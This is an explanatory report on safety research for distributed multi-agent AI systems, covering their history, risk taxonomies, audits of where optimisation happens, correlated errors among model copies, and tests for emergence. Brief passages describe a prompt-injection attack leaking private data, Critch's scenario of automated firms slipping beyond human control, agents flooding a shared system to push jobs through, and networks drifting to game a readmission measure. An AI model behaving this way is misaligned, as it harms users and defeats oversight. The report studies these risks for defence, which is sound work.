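# Safety research questions for distributed multi-agent systems without a central optimiser

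## What a system without a central optimiser is, and why its safety is a separate question

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that act on their own information and respond to one another. Some of these systems have a central optimiser, a single model or controller that decides what the whole group should do and keeps whatever behaviour scores best. In a system without one, each program works on its own task, and some form of feedback gives certain programs or messages more influence than others. The group's overall result comes from these interactions, without any component choosing it.

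AI safety research developed around a different case, a single powerful model that its developer can test, retrain and switch off. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the field's methods assume such a model. These methods include training on human ratings of answers and monitoring a model's written reasoning. A developer can apply them to every member of a group, but whether the group then behaves well is a separate question, because its behaviour also depends on which members communicate with each other and on what the feedback rewards.

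Groups of agents can already be very large. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal OpenAI system's proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The work took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...* (2026). However, the size of a group doesn't show whether it has a central controller. Ten thousand agents pose much the same safety problem as one big program if they all take orders from one program, while even thirty agents pose a different problem if they trade with each other and take orders from nobody.

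### A bread market and an ant colony

A small town's bread market illustrates the basic terms. Each baker is an agent, something that takes in information and chooses actions towards a goal. (In AI, the agent is a program, today usually a language model with tools such as a web browser or a payment account.) A baker's local objective, meaning what the agent is rewarded for or told to do, is profit. The feedback signal is payment. Bakers whose loaves sell can buy a second oven, and bakers whose loaves don't sell close, so payment gives some agents more influence later. The town council wants cheap, safe bread. This is the intended outcome, meaning what the people responsible want the whole system to bring about.

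An optimiser is anything that searches through options and keeps the ones that score higher on some measure. Every baker in a town is a small optimiser. Nobody compares all the possible bread supplies for the whole town and picks the best, yet the shelves still hold roughly the right number of loaves each morning.

Ant colonies do something similar with much simpler members. A foraging ant lays a chemical trail on its way back from food, and this trail serves as the feedback signal, since ants tend to follow stronger trails. An ant completes more trips per hour on a short route, so the trail there builds up faster and draws more ants, while the trail on the long route evaporates. Most of the colony ends up on the short route, although no ant has compared the two.

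Ant colonies are a slightly misleading example of a system without a central optimiser. Over millions of years, natural selection eliminated colonies whose trail rules led to starvation, so an optimiser for the whole colony did exist in the past. A newly deployed network of AI agents has not gone through this selection, so the success of ants is weak evidence that the network will work.

### Three ways to build the same thing

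Tomašev and colleagues use the example of a financial analysis report. A single model could do all the searching, reading, calculating and writing for it, and there would then be one system to test and switch off.

Their own version uses an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and assigns the pieces to others. Agent A sends agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C pulls revenue and net income out of the filings, agent D runs code to look for trends, and A writes the summary. No agent could have produced the analysis alone, but A assigns the work, so anyone who wants to know why the analysis came out as it did can start with A.

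Without A, an agent that needs revenue figures buys them from whichever document-reader has a good record or a low price, and the document-reader buys its filings from a searcher. The system still produces reports, but their quality now depends on which agents win repeat business, and there is no obvious place to start looking when a report is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues also think agents could borrow or buy each other's skills without a central orchestrator.

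Real systems will often fall between these designs, and they can shift from one to another. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, warn that an orchestrator with access to every tool and all information effectively recreates the single dominant model. A diagram showing many components is therefore weak evidence that a system has no central optimiser.

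A group of peers may also become an agent in its own right. In the interview *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List says that to be an agent, a group must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. A corporation can meet all three conditions. A crowd flowing through a public square doesn't qualify, though it may show patterns that nobody planned.

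### Terms from safety research and game theory

*Inner misalignment* occurs when a selection process produces something that pursues a different goal from the one selected for. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but produced people who like sugar and use contraception. A model trained to score well on a task can likewise learn to pursue something that merely correlated with high scores during training.

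*Corrigibility* is willingness to accept correction or shutdown from the people responsible. Testers can probe a single model for this disposition, but a bread market doesn't have it, because there is nobody in the market whom a council could order to correct it or shut it down.

*Goodhart's law* is the principle that a measure stops measuring well when people use it as a target. If a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they finish, staff make their calls shorter, and soon the manager can no longer tell from the count whether anybody got help.

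A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per participant, from which no participant can gain by changing their own choice alone. If *s* stands for the choices, *u* for the payoffs and −*i* for everyone except participant *i*, the condition is *u_i*(*s_i*, *s_−i*) ≥ *u_i*(*s′_i*, *s_−i*) for every *i* and every alternative *s′_i*. This condition does not require the result to be good. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, describe a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, ten carry on, and only the ten come home with a catch. If captains care only about the catch, each does better by carrying on whatever the others do, so in equilibrium all hundred boats carry on towards the whales. Bariach and Law expect well-behaved AI agents to face the same disadvantage against less scrupulous ones as the boats that turned back.

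*Emergence* means that the whole has a property that none of its parts has alone. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes an experiment by his own group in which language-model agents met in pairs and earned a reward for picking the same name as their partner. The population settled on shared names, and it could develop a strong preference for one of them even when no agent showed that preference individually. The preference was harmless, but examining every agent separately would not have revealed it.

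*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same logic to failures in 15 simulated scenarios. The researchers kept each agent's role, prompt and objective fixed and changed only features of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom, which agents appeared to have authority, and the incentives. Because the agents' instructions stayed the same, a failure that occurred under some of these conditions but not others must be partly due to the interaction.

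### How the idea developed

Much of the present discussion goes back to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating, designing or developing new services. Earlier writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined one agent with one goal for the world. Many people in the field assumed that a collection of highly capable agents would amount to a single agent anyway, but Drexler thought the case for this was extraordinarily weak.

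Drexler's argument starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions must act as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. This result holds for each agent separately but doesn't carry over to the group. In a textbook example (not Drexler's), three agents vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each agent's ranking is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because it would need *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which is impossible.

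Drexler also points out that someone who deals with several agents can take a question to one of them or to its competitor, which isn't possible with a single agent.

Although all this shows that a group need not behave as one agent, Drexler accepts that it still could. Builders could combine services into a unitary agent, or selection pressures could produce one that nobody planned. He also expected perverse interactions among services to be a routine nuisance. He left the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the group to further study.

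In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) considered a case that Drexler's services leave out, in which many artificial general intelligences (AGIs) work together. An AGI is a system that can do any task humans routinely do. The AGIs in Ngo's group are fairly similar and free to change roles, perhaps because they all started as copies of one model. Compared with a single AGI of equal ability, such a group has both safety advantages and disadvantages. Its members have to send each other messages, which people might be able to read, although designers need not keep the messages slow or legible. Members with different goals may work against each other, making the group less goal-directed than a single AGI would be. Competition between members could also lead the whole group to behave dangerously.

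Retraining also looks harder for a group. An agent that starts to learn a new skill can get in the others' way, which lowers the reward and teaches the agent to stop trying. Ngo concluded that the danger would depend mainly on how developers train the members, and that he couldn't say which kind of AGI to prefer if the training were the same.

A commenter on Ngo's post doubts that the distinction between one AI and many is real, and suggests sharpening it by cutting all the cables between two sets of computers and seeing whether both sides still show optimising behaviour. The test is crude but useful. Workers cut off from their orchestrator would finish their current task and wait, while traders cut off from half the market would keep trading.

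*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) shifted attention from the members of a system to the process they take part in. A robust agent-agnostic process keeps heading for the same result when something disturbs one participant, regardless of which participant plays which role. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and the person in front may change several times. It can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go to the restaurant than to persuade just one member.

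Critch's AI example is a story he calls the Production Web. Companies automate their management because those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, people lose the ability to follow what the companies do or to stop them, and eventually resources that humans need to survive run out. Critch tells three versions of the story. Management is automated first in one and engineering in another. In the last, the banks automate along with everybody else, whereas earlier the companies had bypassed them. All three end the same way because the same competitive pressure drives them. He regards that pressure as a control loop, which pushes the world back on course much as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. Aligning or shutting down one company's system may therefore achieve little, since another company can take over its part. Critch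 wanted research on both the agents and the pressure. The stories are fiction, and readers have disputed whether they show anything beyond ordinary misalignment inside the companies.

By February 2025 the field had a taxonomy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report with more than forty authors, sort failures by the agents' goals and by what the designers wanted. Agents that share a goal and still fail to cooperate have miscoordinated. When their goals differ and they fail to cooperate, the report calls it conflict. Collusion is cooperation where the designers wanted competition, as in a market. Seven risk factors feed these failures:

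- information that some agents have and others lack
- network effects, where a small change in the connections alters the whole group's behaviour
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops
- trouble making credible commitments
- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that only the group has
- security holes peculiar to groups

Hammond and colleagues leave out anything that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. They also say they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, so their taxonomy can't settle whether distribution is good or bad overall.

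The "patchwork AGI" hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues followed in December 2025. They suggest that general ability may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it, because the group can pass each task to whichever member does it best. They argue this partly on economic grounds. A top model is too expensive for most jobs, so cheap specialists multiply, and shared protocols (standard formats through which agents reach tools and one another) let them find each other. The change might be gradual, or sudden if someone adds a better orchestrator. People might not recognise it at first, since no individual system would pass a test for general intelligence. The paper also proposes safeguards, mostly rules for the markets in which agents would trade.

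The paper's premise that most models could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours is out of date. By late 2026, the best models often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes it more likely that a single model gets there first. The economic argument for specialists doesn't depend on that premise.

### Does distribution make AI safer?

Drexler thought it could, and Hyland and colleagues have recently argued for it at length. They want builders to deliberately limit what each agent can see, compute and do, and to get broad ability by combining agents. A calculator is bounded in their sense because it is close to perfect at arithmetic but useless for proving a theorem.

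Their most concrete example is an office assistant that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to the outside world. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page may get such an assistant to leak the data. Give the three powers to three separate agents, with narrow and logged channels between them, and no one agent can carry out the theft. (All three together still could, if the channels let the planted instructions through.)

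They also argue that engineers can trace a failure to a component and fix it without bringing down the rest of the system, and that whoever captures one agent, whether a thief, a government or a misaligned model, gets only that agent's share of the power. Drexler adds that independent services can check each other's work, with some proposing plans and others criticising those plans.

Hammond and colleagues describe dangers that remain even when each agent is safe on its own. Agents that serve their owners faithfully can still come into conflict when the owners' interests diverge, and errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. Baronchelli gives the example of two Amazon booksellers whose algorithms set prices for a biology textbook by tracking each other, which raised the listed price to $23,698,655.93 in 2011. He also cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a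 large automated seller's trades interacted with those of high-frequency trading firms, and American markets fell steeply and recovered most of the loss in about thirty minutes.

List uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where harm has occurred and nobody can trace it to any person's action. The law closes that gap for companies by making the company liable, and a court can take its assets. It's unclear what a court would take from a loose network of agents with many owners.

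*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment from one who expects humanity to lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too heavily to "just turn it off". Another comment describes multi-agent systems as more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own. Both comments are opinions given without supporting measurements.

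The optimists and the pessimists disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly describing different systems. Hyland and colleagues defend networks designed with tight permissions and readable channels. They concede that agent networks are now forming around systems that nobody designed that way, and these networks worry Bariach and Law. Knowing that a system is distributed is therefore little help in judging its safety, and an assessor has to find out whether it has such limits and whether they hold.

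Drexler's mutual checks only work if the members differ from one another. Tomašev and colleagues, however, observe that agents may be copies of one base model, and they count this as an advantage because copies should coordinate more easily. It is hard to get both easy coordination and reliable checks. Copies are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time, a condition researchers call monoculture, and a checker tends to miss errors that come from blind spots it shares with the agent it is checking.

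### An invented hospital network

In a hypothetical network, a thousand hospitals each run an agent that reads the hospital's own patient records and suggests treatments to its doctors. When a patient goes home, the agent sends the other 999 agents a short report on the complaint, the treatment and the result. All the agents consult these reports when they suggest treatments. Every month the software checks what share of each hospital's patients came back within 30 days. The lower the share, the more weight every agent gives that hospital's reports, so a hospital at 10% has twice the weight of one at 20%.

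Each agent's local objective is to suggest the treatment most likely to help the individual patient. The feedback signal is the readmission rate, and the intended outcome for the health ministry, which pays for the system, is healthier patients across the country. Patient records stay at each hospital, and no agent sees all of them. Nobody decides what the thousand hospitals will prescribe for pneumonia next spring, but most of them may well be prescribing the same treatment by then.

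Suppose the vendor tells the ministry that the network is safe because it has no central optimiser. An official could reasonably ask:

- Is that true? The weighting rule applies one measure to everybody, and a single company may have trained the model behind all thousand agents.
- If readmissions fall, are patients better off? A patient who dies at home doesn't come back either.
- Could the network drift towards treatments that protect a hospital's weight, without any agent having that aim? How would anyone notice?
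- The vendor tested one agent on thousands of cases. How much does that establish about a thousand agents that read each other's reports?
- What can the network do that one agent can't, and does the answer change when the vendor installs a newer model?
- Who can stop it, how quickly, and what do the doctors do that afternoon?
- What has already gone wrong in systems like this one?
- Which of the vendor's claims rest on a comparison with something simpler, such as a single agent with the same computing budget?

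## Finding where the optimisation happens

Several separate decisions shape what a group of agents does, and a system may leave one of them to its members while a single company or program makes another. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats centralised and decentralised coordination as the two ends of one range, with intermediate systems between them. An auditor needs six such ranges, one for each of these questions:

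1. Who trained the agents?
2. Who set their goals?
3. Who assigns the work?
4. Who scores the results?
5. Who decides which messages travel?
6. Who runs the infrastructure?

### The audit

Training is the first place to look because it is usually over before anyone can watch the agents interact. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, one standard design is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm has access to what all the agents observe and do, but after deployment each agent acts on its own observations. Inspecting the deployed system would therefore reveal no central controller, even though a single process shaped every agent's behaviour. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares this design with others that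 are centralised at both stages or at neither.

A multi-agent system can have a central goal and central scoring even when the agents divide up the work themselves. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for security holes in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine and chose where to look, and they coordinated through a shared forum. But all 45 started from the same prompt, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether a finding was new and valid.

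Outside observers can find it hard to see which agent assigns the work. In most deployed systems with an orchestrator, the orchestrator operates behind the scenes, according to *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026). One example it gives is Perplexity Computer, a commercial product that coordinates 19 specialised models through a central reasoning engine. An auditor should therefore read the logs to see which agents sent tasks to which others.

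Scoring probably deserves the most time. In a bread market each customer judges the loaves, and customers can disagree. If an online platform instead ranks all the bakers by one formula, that formula largely determines which bakers grow, so the platform comes close to being a central optimiser even though it never tells anybody what to bake.

Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, list what an auditor would want to know about messages: which agents can address which others, who sees which outputs and how soon, whether agents act in turn or all at once, and what they remember. They propose changing these features one at a time to see which ones matter. In one application, they simulated a social network for agents and varied each news item's number of likes and position in the feed to find out which made agents crowd onto the same items. If position matters, whoever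 writes the feed's ranking rule has some central control over the group.

Finally, the audit should include infrastructure providers, even though a cloud provider doesn't usually select the group's behaviour by any measure and so isn't an optimiser. A provider that replaces the model behind all the agents can change the whole group at once. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also warns that relying on a few cloud and model providers for critical functions creates a single point of failure.

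Suppose the official puts the six questions to the vendor of the hospital network and gets these answers:

| Question | Answer for the hospital network | Central or distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The vendor trained one model and installed it at all 1,000 hospitals | Central |
| Goals | The vendor wrote one instruction for every agent: suggest the treatment most likely to help this patient | Central |
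| Work | Each agent deals with whoever comes to its hospital | Distributed |
| Scoring | One formula turns each hospital's readmission rate into a weight every month | Central |
| Messages | Every report goes to all the other agents, but the formula sets how much it counts | Mixed |
| Infrastructure | Hospitals keep their own records, and the vendor's servers run the model | Mixed |

Given these answers, the vendor's claim is true of the daily work but misleading about most of the rest. Although the network has no central planner, a central measure, the readmission rate, helps decide whose habits spread. An assessor with a week should spend most of it examining that formula and the model's training.

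### Copies of one model

A monoculture, in which every agent runs a copy of the same model, is a hidden form of centralisation. One training run has largely determined how all the agents will respond to a given kind of case, so a thousand hospitals that each consult their own copy are in much the same position as a thousand hospitals that phone the same doctor.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* expects agents from different firms to converge on similar strategies, even without collaborating, if they learned from overlapping data and run on similar models. Agents can also become alike by adjusting their choices to match one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calls this strategic monoculture and distinguishes it from primary monoculture, in which agents are alike by default. A buyer who mixes suppliers reduces the default similarity, but agents that gain by matching may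 still find a way to do so.

Anthropic found cases in which agents made similar choices by default. When 30 agents running on the same model started together on building a computer game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, multiple agents in multiple runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the agents in another swarm were each asked to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

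Thirty agents with the same plan for a scarce resource can cause more trouble than thirty branches with clashing names. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

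Anthropic reports no comparison with a mixed group of models, so it's unclear how much of that flood came from the agents' similarity. Different people can also flood a website when they all want the same concert tickets and keep reloading the page. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and contexts and presumably won't all be Claude models. Even so, it expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. The hospital network is closer to the experiments, since all its agents have the same model and instruction.

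### How many independent opinions a group has

If 900 of the 1,000 hospital agents recommend the same drug, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the agents are wrong together. A short calculation makes this precise.

Suppose *n* agents estimate the same quantity, and each agent's error has variance *v*. Let *r* be the average correlation between the errors of two different agents, so that *r* = 0 means unrelated errors and *r* = 1 means identical ones. The variance of the group's average error adds up *n* variances of size *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of average size *rv*, and divides the total by *n*²:

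Var(average) = [*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] / *n*² = (*v*/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

For *m* agents with independent errors, the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *n* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding a million more agents would barely raise this number, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for samples whose members resemble each other. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it the same way for right-or-wrong votes, whose variance is *p*(1 − *p*) if each vote is right with probability *p*.

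The formula describes the spread of an average, and a majority vote can do better than it implies. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a counterexample in which all the agents copy a single answer with probability *r* and otherwise answer independently. Any two agents then have correlation *r*, so the effective number still can't exceed 1/*r*. But suppose there are 1,000 agents, each right 60% of the time, and *r* = 0.1. Nine times out of ten they answer independently, and the majority is almost certain to be right. The rest of the time they all give the copied answer, which is right 60% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 96% of the time, compared with about 73% for ten independent agents of the same quality.

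If most agents misjudge the same kinds of patient, the majority vote will be wrong about those patients too, however many agents vote. An assessor who relies on majority votes should therefore measure their accuracy as well as calculate *n*_eff.

### Measurements of shared failure

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The tasks came from retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a watchlist, and fixed code checked whether each agent had met its requirements. In 6,000 of the missions, both agents ran the same model, Mistral Small 24B. One agent failed 39.4% of the time and the other 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of these missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. In 90.0% of the missions where at least one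 agent failed, both did.

The correlation of errors was 0.916, so by the formula the two agents were equivalent to 1.04 independent ones. On these numbers, a reviewer that is a copy of the writer adds very little. Some of the overlap could have arisen because the second agent worked from the first one's output, but failures also coincided when the agents worked in parallel without seeing each other's output.

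Swapping the second agent for a different model weakened the link between the two agents' failures but didn't remove it. The odds ratio is one agent's odds of failing when the other fails, divided by its odds of failing when the other succeeds, and it equals 1 if the failures are independent. It fell from about 780 to about 130 with a smaller model from the same vendor, and to about 110 with a model from a different vendor. The difference between 130 and 110 was within the margin of error, and changing vendor as well as model made no consistent difference in the other arrangements either. The models were small, and stronger ones would fail less often on such tasks, but that wouldn't make their remaining failures independent.

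A panel of models from many vendors can also have far fewer independent opinions than members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. A larger panel of the same kind would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

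The majority vote also lost accuracy in this case. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli found that annotator disagreement accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall.

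Better models may not solve the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared, for each pair of models, the part of their trades not explained by the gap between price and true value. More capable pairs traded more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The evidence for this trend is weaker than the statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models and so overlap heavily. If the trend is real, mixing vendors will achieve less as models improve.

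Similar behaviour can be helpful too. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which copies of one language model replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the copies had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. When they all read commentary falsely claiming that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error in a market made up entirely of copies rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Agreement among a thousand hospital agents would likewise be useful as long as nothing misled them all.

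Communication can make agents even more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions and then revise their answers after reading each other's. On hard arithmetic problems, agreement among the copies rose from 0.51 to 0.78, where 1 is complete agreement, and their answers were never more varied than those of about 1.8 independent agents. When copies reconsidered only their own answers, the equivalent number of independent agents reached about 6. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely (0.97) before reading each other's answers. These figures measure variety in answers, which also falls when copies agree on the right answer, and they aren't directly comparable with Kohli's.

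Mixing model families was the only remedy Bertalanič and Fortuna tried that got a group past its ceiling. Their mixed teams combined three small models, whereas Kohli's panel combined seven families of mostly larger models and still amounted to only about two independent votes. Mixing models is worth doing, but a list of vendors is a poor guide to how independent the models are.

The ministry could ask the vendor to measure *r* directly by running the agents on the same few thousand past cases and marking each suggestion against what is now known about the patient. Since all the agents are copies, *r* could easily be closer to 0.9 than to 0.1, and at 0.9 the thousand agents would count as 1.1. Each hospital's own records would add some variety, but the ministry would need the measurement to know how much.

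### Does the whole behave as one agent?

Agents that make correlated errors are less useful as a group than the same number of agents with independent errors. But a group can also have emergent properties, and it may even be an agent in its own right. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open how far copies of one model can gain abilities by working together.

Information theory can be used to test for part of this. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) divides the mutual information between several agents and an outcome into three kinds. Unique information is available from only one agent, redundant information from any of several, and synergistic information only from the agents taken together. For example, suppose two agents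 each hold a random 0 or 1, and the outcome is whether the digits match. Neither digit alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it, so the whole bit is synergistic. Perfect copies in the same state can supply only redundant information, so Riedl and Rosas think synergy requires agents to differ in role or context.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied this idea to a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what they guessed, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so the group needs some members to change their numbers while others keep theirs. Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each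 of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the rules. The second added a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality, and the third also added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

The test goes as follows:

1. Record each agent's guess in every round as its distance from an equal share of the target, and label it high or low. Call this *X_k* for agent *k*.
2. Choose a measure of the whole group. Riedl used the group's error *V*, the total minus the target.
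3. Calculate how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next, and subtract what each agent's guess predicts alone: *S* = *I*(*V_t*; *V_t+1*) − Σ*_k* *I*(*X_k,t*; *V_t+1*). If *S* is positive, the whole carries information about its future that the members, taken singly, don't account for.
4. For each pair of agents, calculate how much synergistic information their present guesses carry about their next ones, and take the median over all pairs. This catches some cases that *S* misses, because *S* subtracts redundant information several times over and can turn negative even when synergy exists.
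5. Repeat the calculations on scrambled data. One scramble mixes up which agent made which guess. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time, which keeps each agent's own habits but destroys any alignment between agents. Short records tend to produce positive scores by accident, so only a score above the scrambled ones counts.

When Riedl pooled the groups, both scores were above their scrambled baselines in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on *S*, which is no more than chance would produce. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, who has one network to assess and can't pool it with 199 others.

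Riedl also measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error, which separated the conditions more clearly. This measure was close to zero for groups with only the rules or personas, and clearly positive for groups whose agents were told to think about the others. Even so, the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, presumably because members need to share an aim as well as complement each other. Three other models gave similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B largely failed to stop oscillating. All these results come from one game, chosen because it rewards complementary behaviour.

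Passing the test doesn't show that a group has a goal. The groups with only the rules passed it, and Riedl describes them as stuck in chaotic, uncoordinated states. The same kind of structure arises in very simple systems, such as models of contagion, where nobody would look for a purpose. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine which parts, outcome or timescale to examine. In the game, the group's error was the obvious outcome to choose because the rules set a target. An auditor of the hospital network could choose readmissions, drug spending or length of stay, and might find synergy for all of them.

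Evidence that a system has a goal has to come from successful predictions. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, the alignment researcher Kulveit calls a system an agent if describing it in terms of its aims is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" predicts a good deal in six words, whereas a physical description of the cat would be very long. Similarly, Hammond and colleagues say that it might be unreasonable to think a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but that attributing this goal to the colony may predict its behaviour very well.

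Kulveit regretted that game theory describes agents on the same level well, while nothing as good existed for agents made up of other agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) has since proposed a formal criterion, which counts a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. The paper's example is an actor-critic program, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor picks actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part maximises the reward, but a model with one reward-maximising agent correctly predicts what the pair will do. To rule out empty goals, such as indifference between all outcomes, which is consistent with any behaviour, the paper also requires that the supposed agent's behaviour change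 with its circumstances.

The ministry could try something similar in a simulation of the hospital network. Suppose most agents have come to favour one drug for pneumonia, and the testers make it unavailable. If the agents switch to a range of different treatments, their earlier agreement probably came from shared training or from reading the same reports. If they settle on other ways of keeping readmissions low, including some that do nothing for patients, then "the network minimises readmissions" is a useful prediction, even though no agent has been instructed to do so.

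## Checking whether local rewards add up to the intended outcome

Every agent in a group can do its own job well while the group does badly. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market, in which AI agents bet on future events so that the odds combine what each agent knows. If the agents follow the earliest bets instead of their own information, the odds stop reflecting minority views, even if each agent is betting sensibly. An assessor can look for such failures in advance by comparing what raises an agent's own reward with what improves the outcome for everybody.

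### Two roads to the station

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Drivers in a suburb can take either of two roads to the railway station. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes an hour if everyone uses it and half an hour if half of them do.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it's faster whenever anybody takes the wide one. All the drivers therefore take the narrow road and spend an hour on it. This is a Nash equilibrium, since nobody would arrive sooner by switching. If a share *x* took the narrow road and the rest took the wide one, the average time would be:

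*x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1 = 1 − *x* + *x*²

The average is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. The average at equilibrium is 4/3 times as high, a ratio researchers call the price of anarchy. Inspecting any one driver would not reveal the problem, because each is driving sensibly.

If the delay on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, the ratio never exceeds 4/3, however large the network. The ratio can be higher when delay rises more steeply, and would be about 3.5 if the narrow road took *x*¹⁰ hours. Shared computer systems often slow down abruptly near full capacity, so the steeper case may be the better guide for AI agents.

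Extra connections can also do harm, an effect known as Braess's paradox. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives an example with six travellers and two routes between two towns. Each route has one stretch that costs each user 10 times the number of travellers on it, and another that costs 50 plus the number of travellers on it. With three travellers on each route, everyone's total cost is 30 + 53 = 83. A new low-cost link between the routes then lets travellers use both stretches of the first kind and neither of the second. In the new equilibrium, each stretch of the first kind carries four travellers, and everyone's total cost rises to 92. A builder who adds channels between agents should therefore measure whether the group does better, even if every agent welcomes the new channel.

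### World utility and private utilities

In *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked what each agent in a distributed system should try to maximise so that the whole system produces a desired result. Most fields that study distributed systems work in the other direction, starting from the behaviour of the parts and working out what the whole will do.

Their framework has a *world utility* *G*, which scores the entire history of the system, and a *private utility* *g_i* for each agent *i*, which that agent tries to increase by trial and error. The designer must choose private utilities that lead to a high *G* with little or no central communication or control, and without a detailed model of the system.

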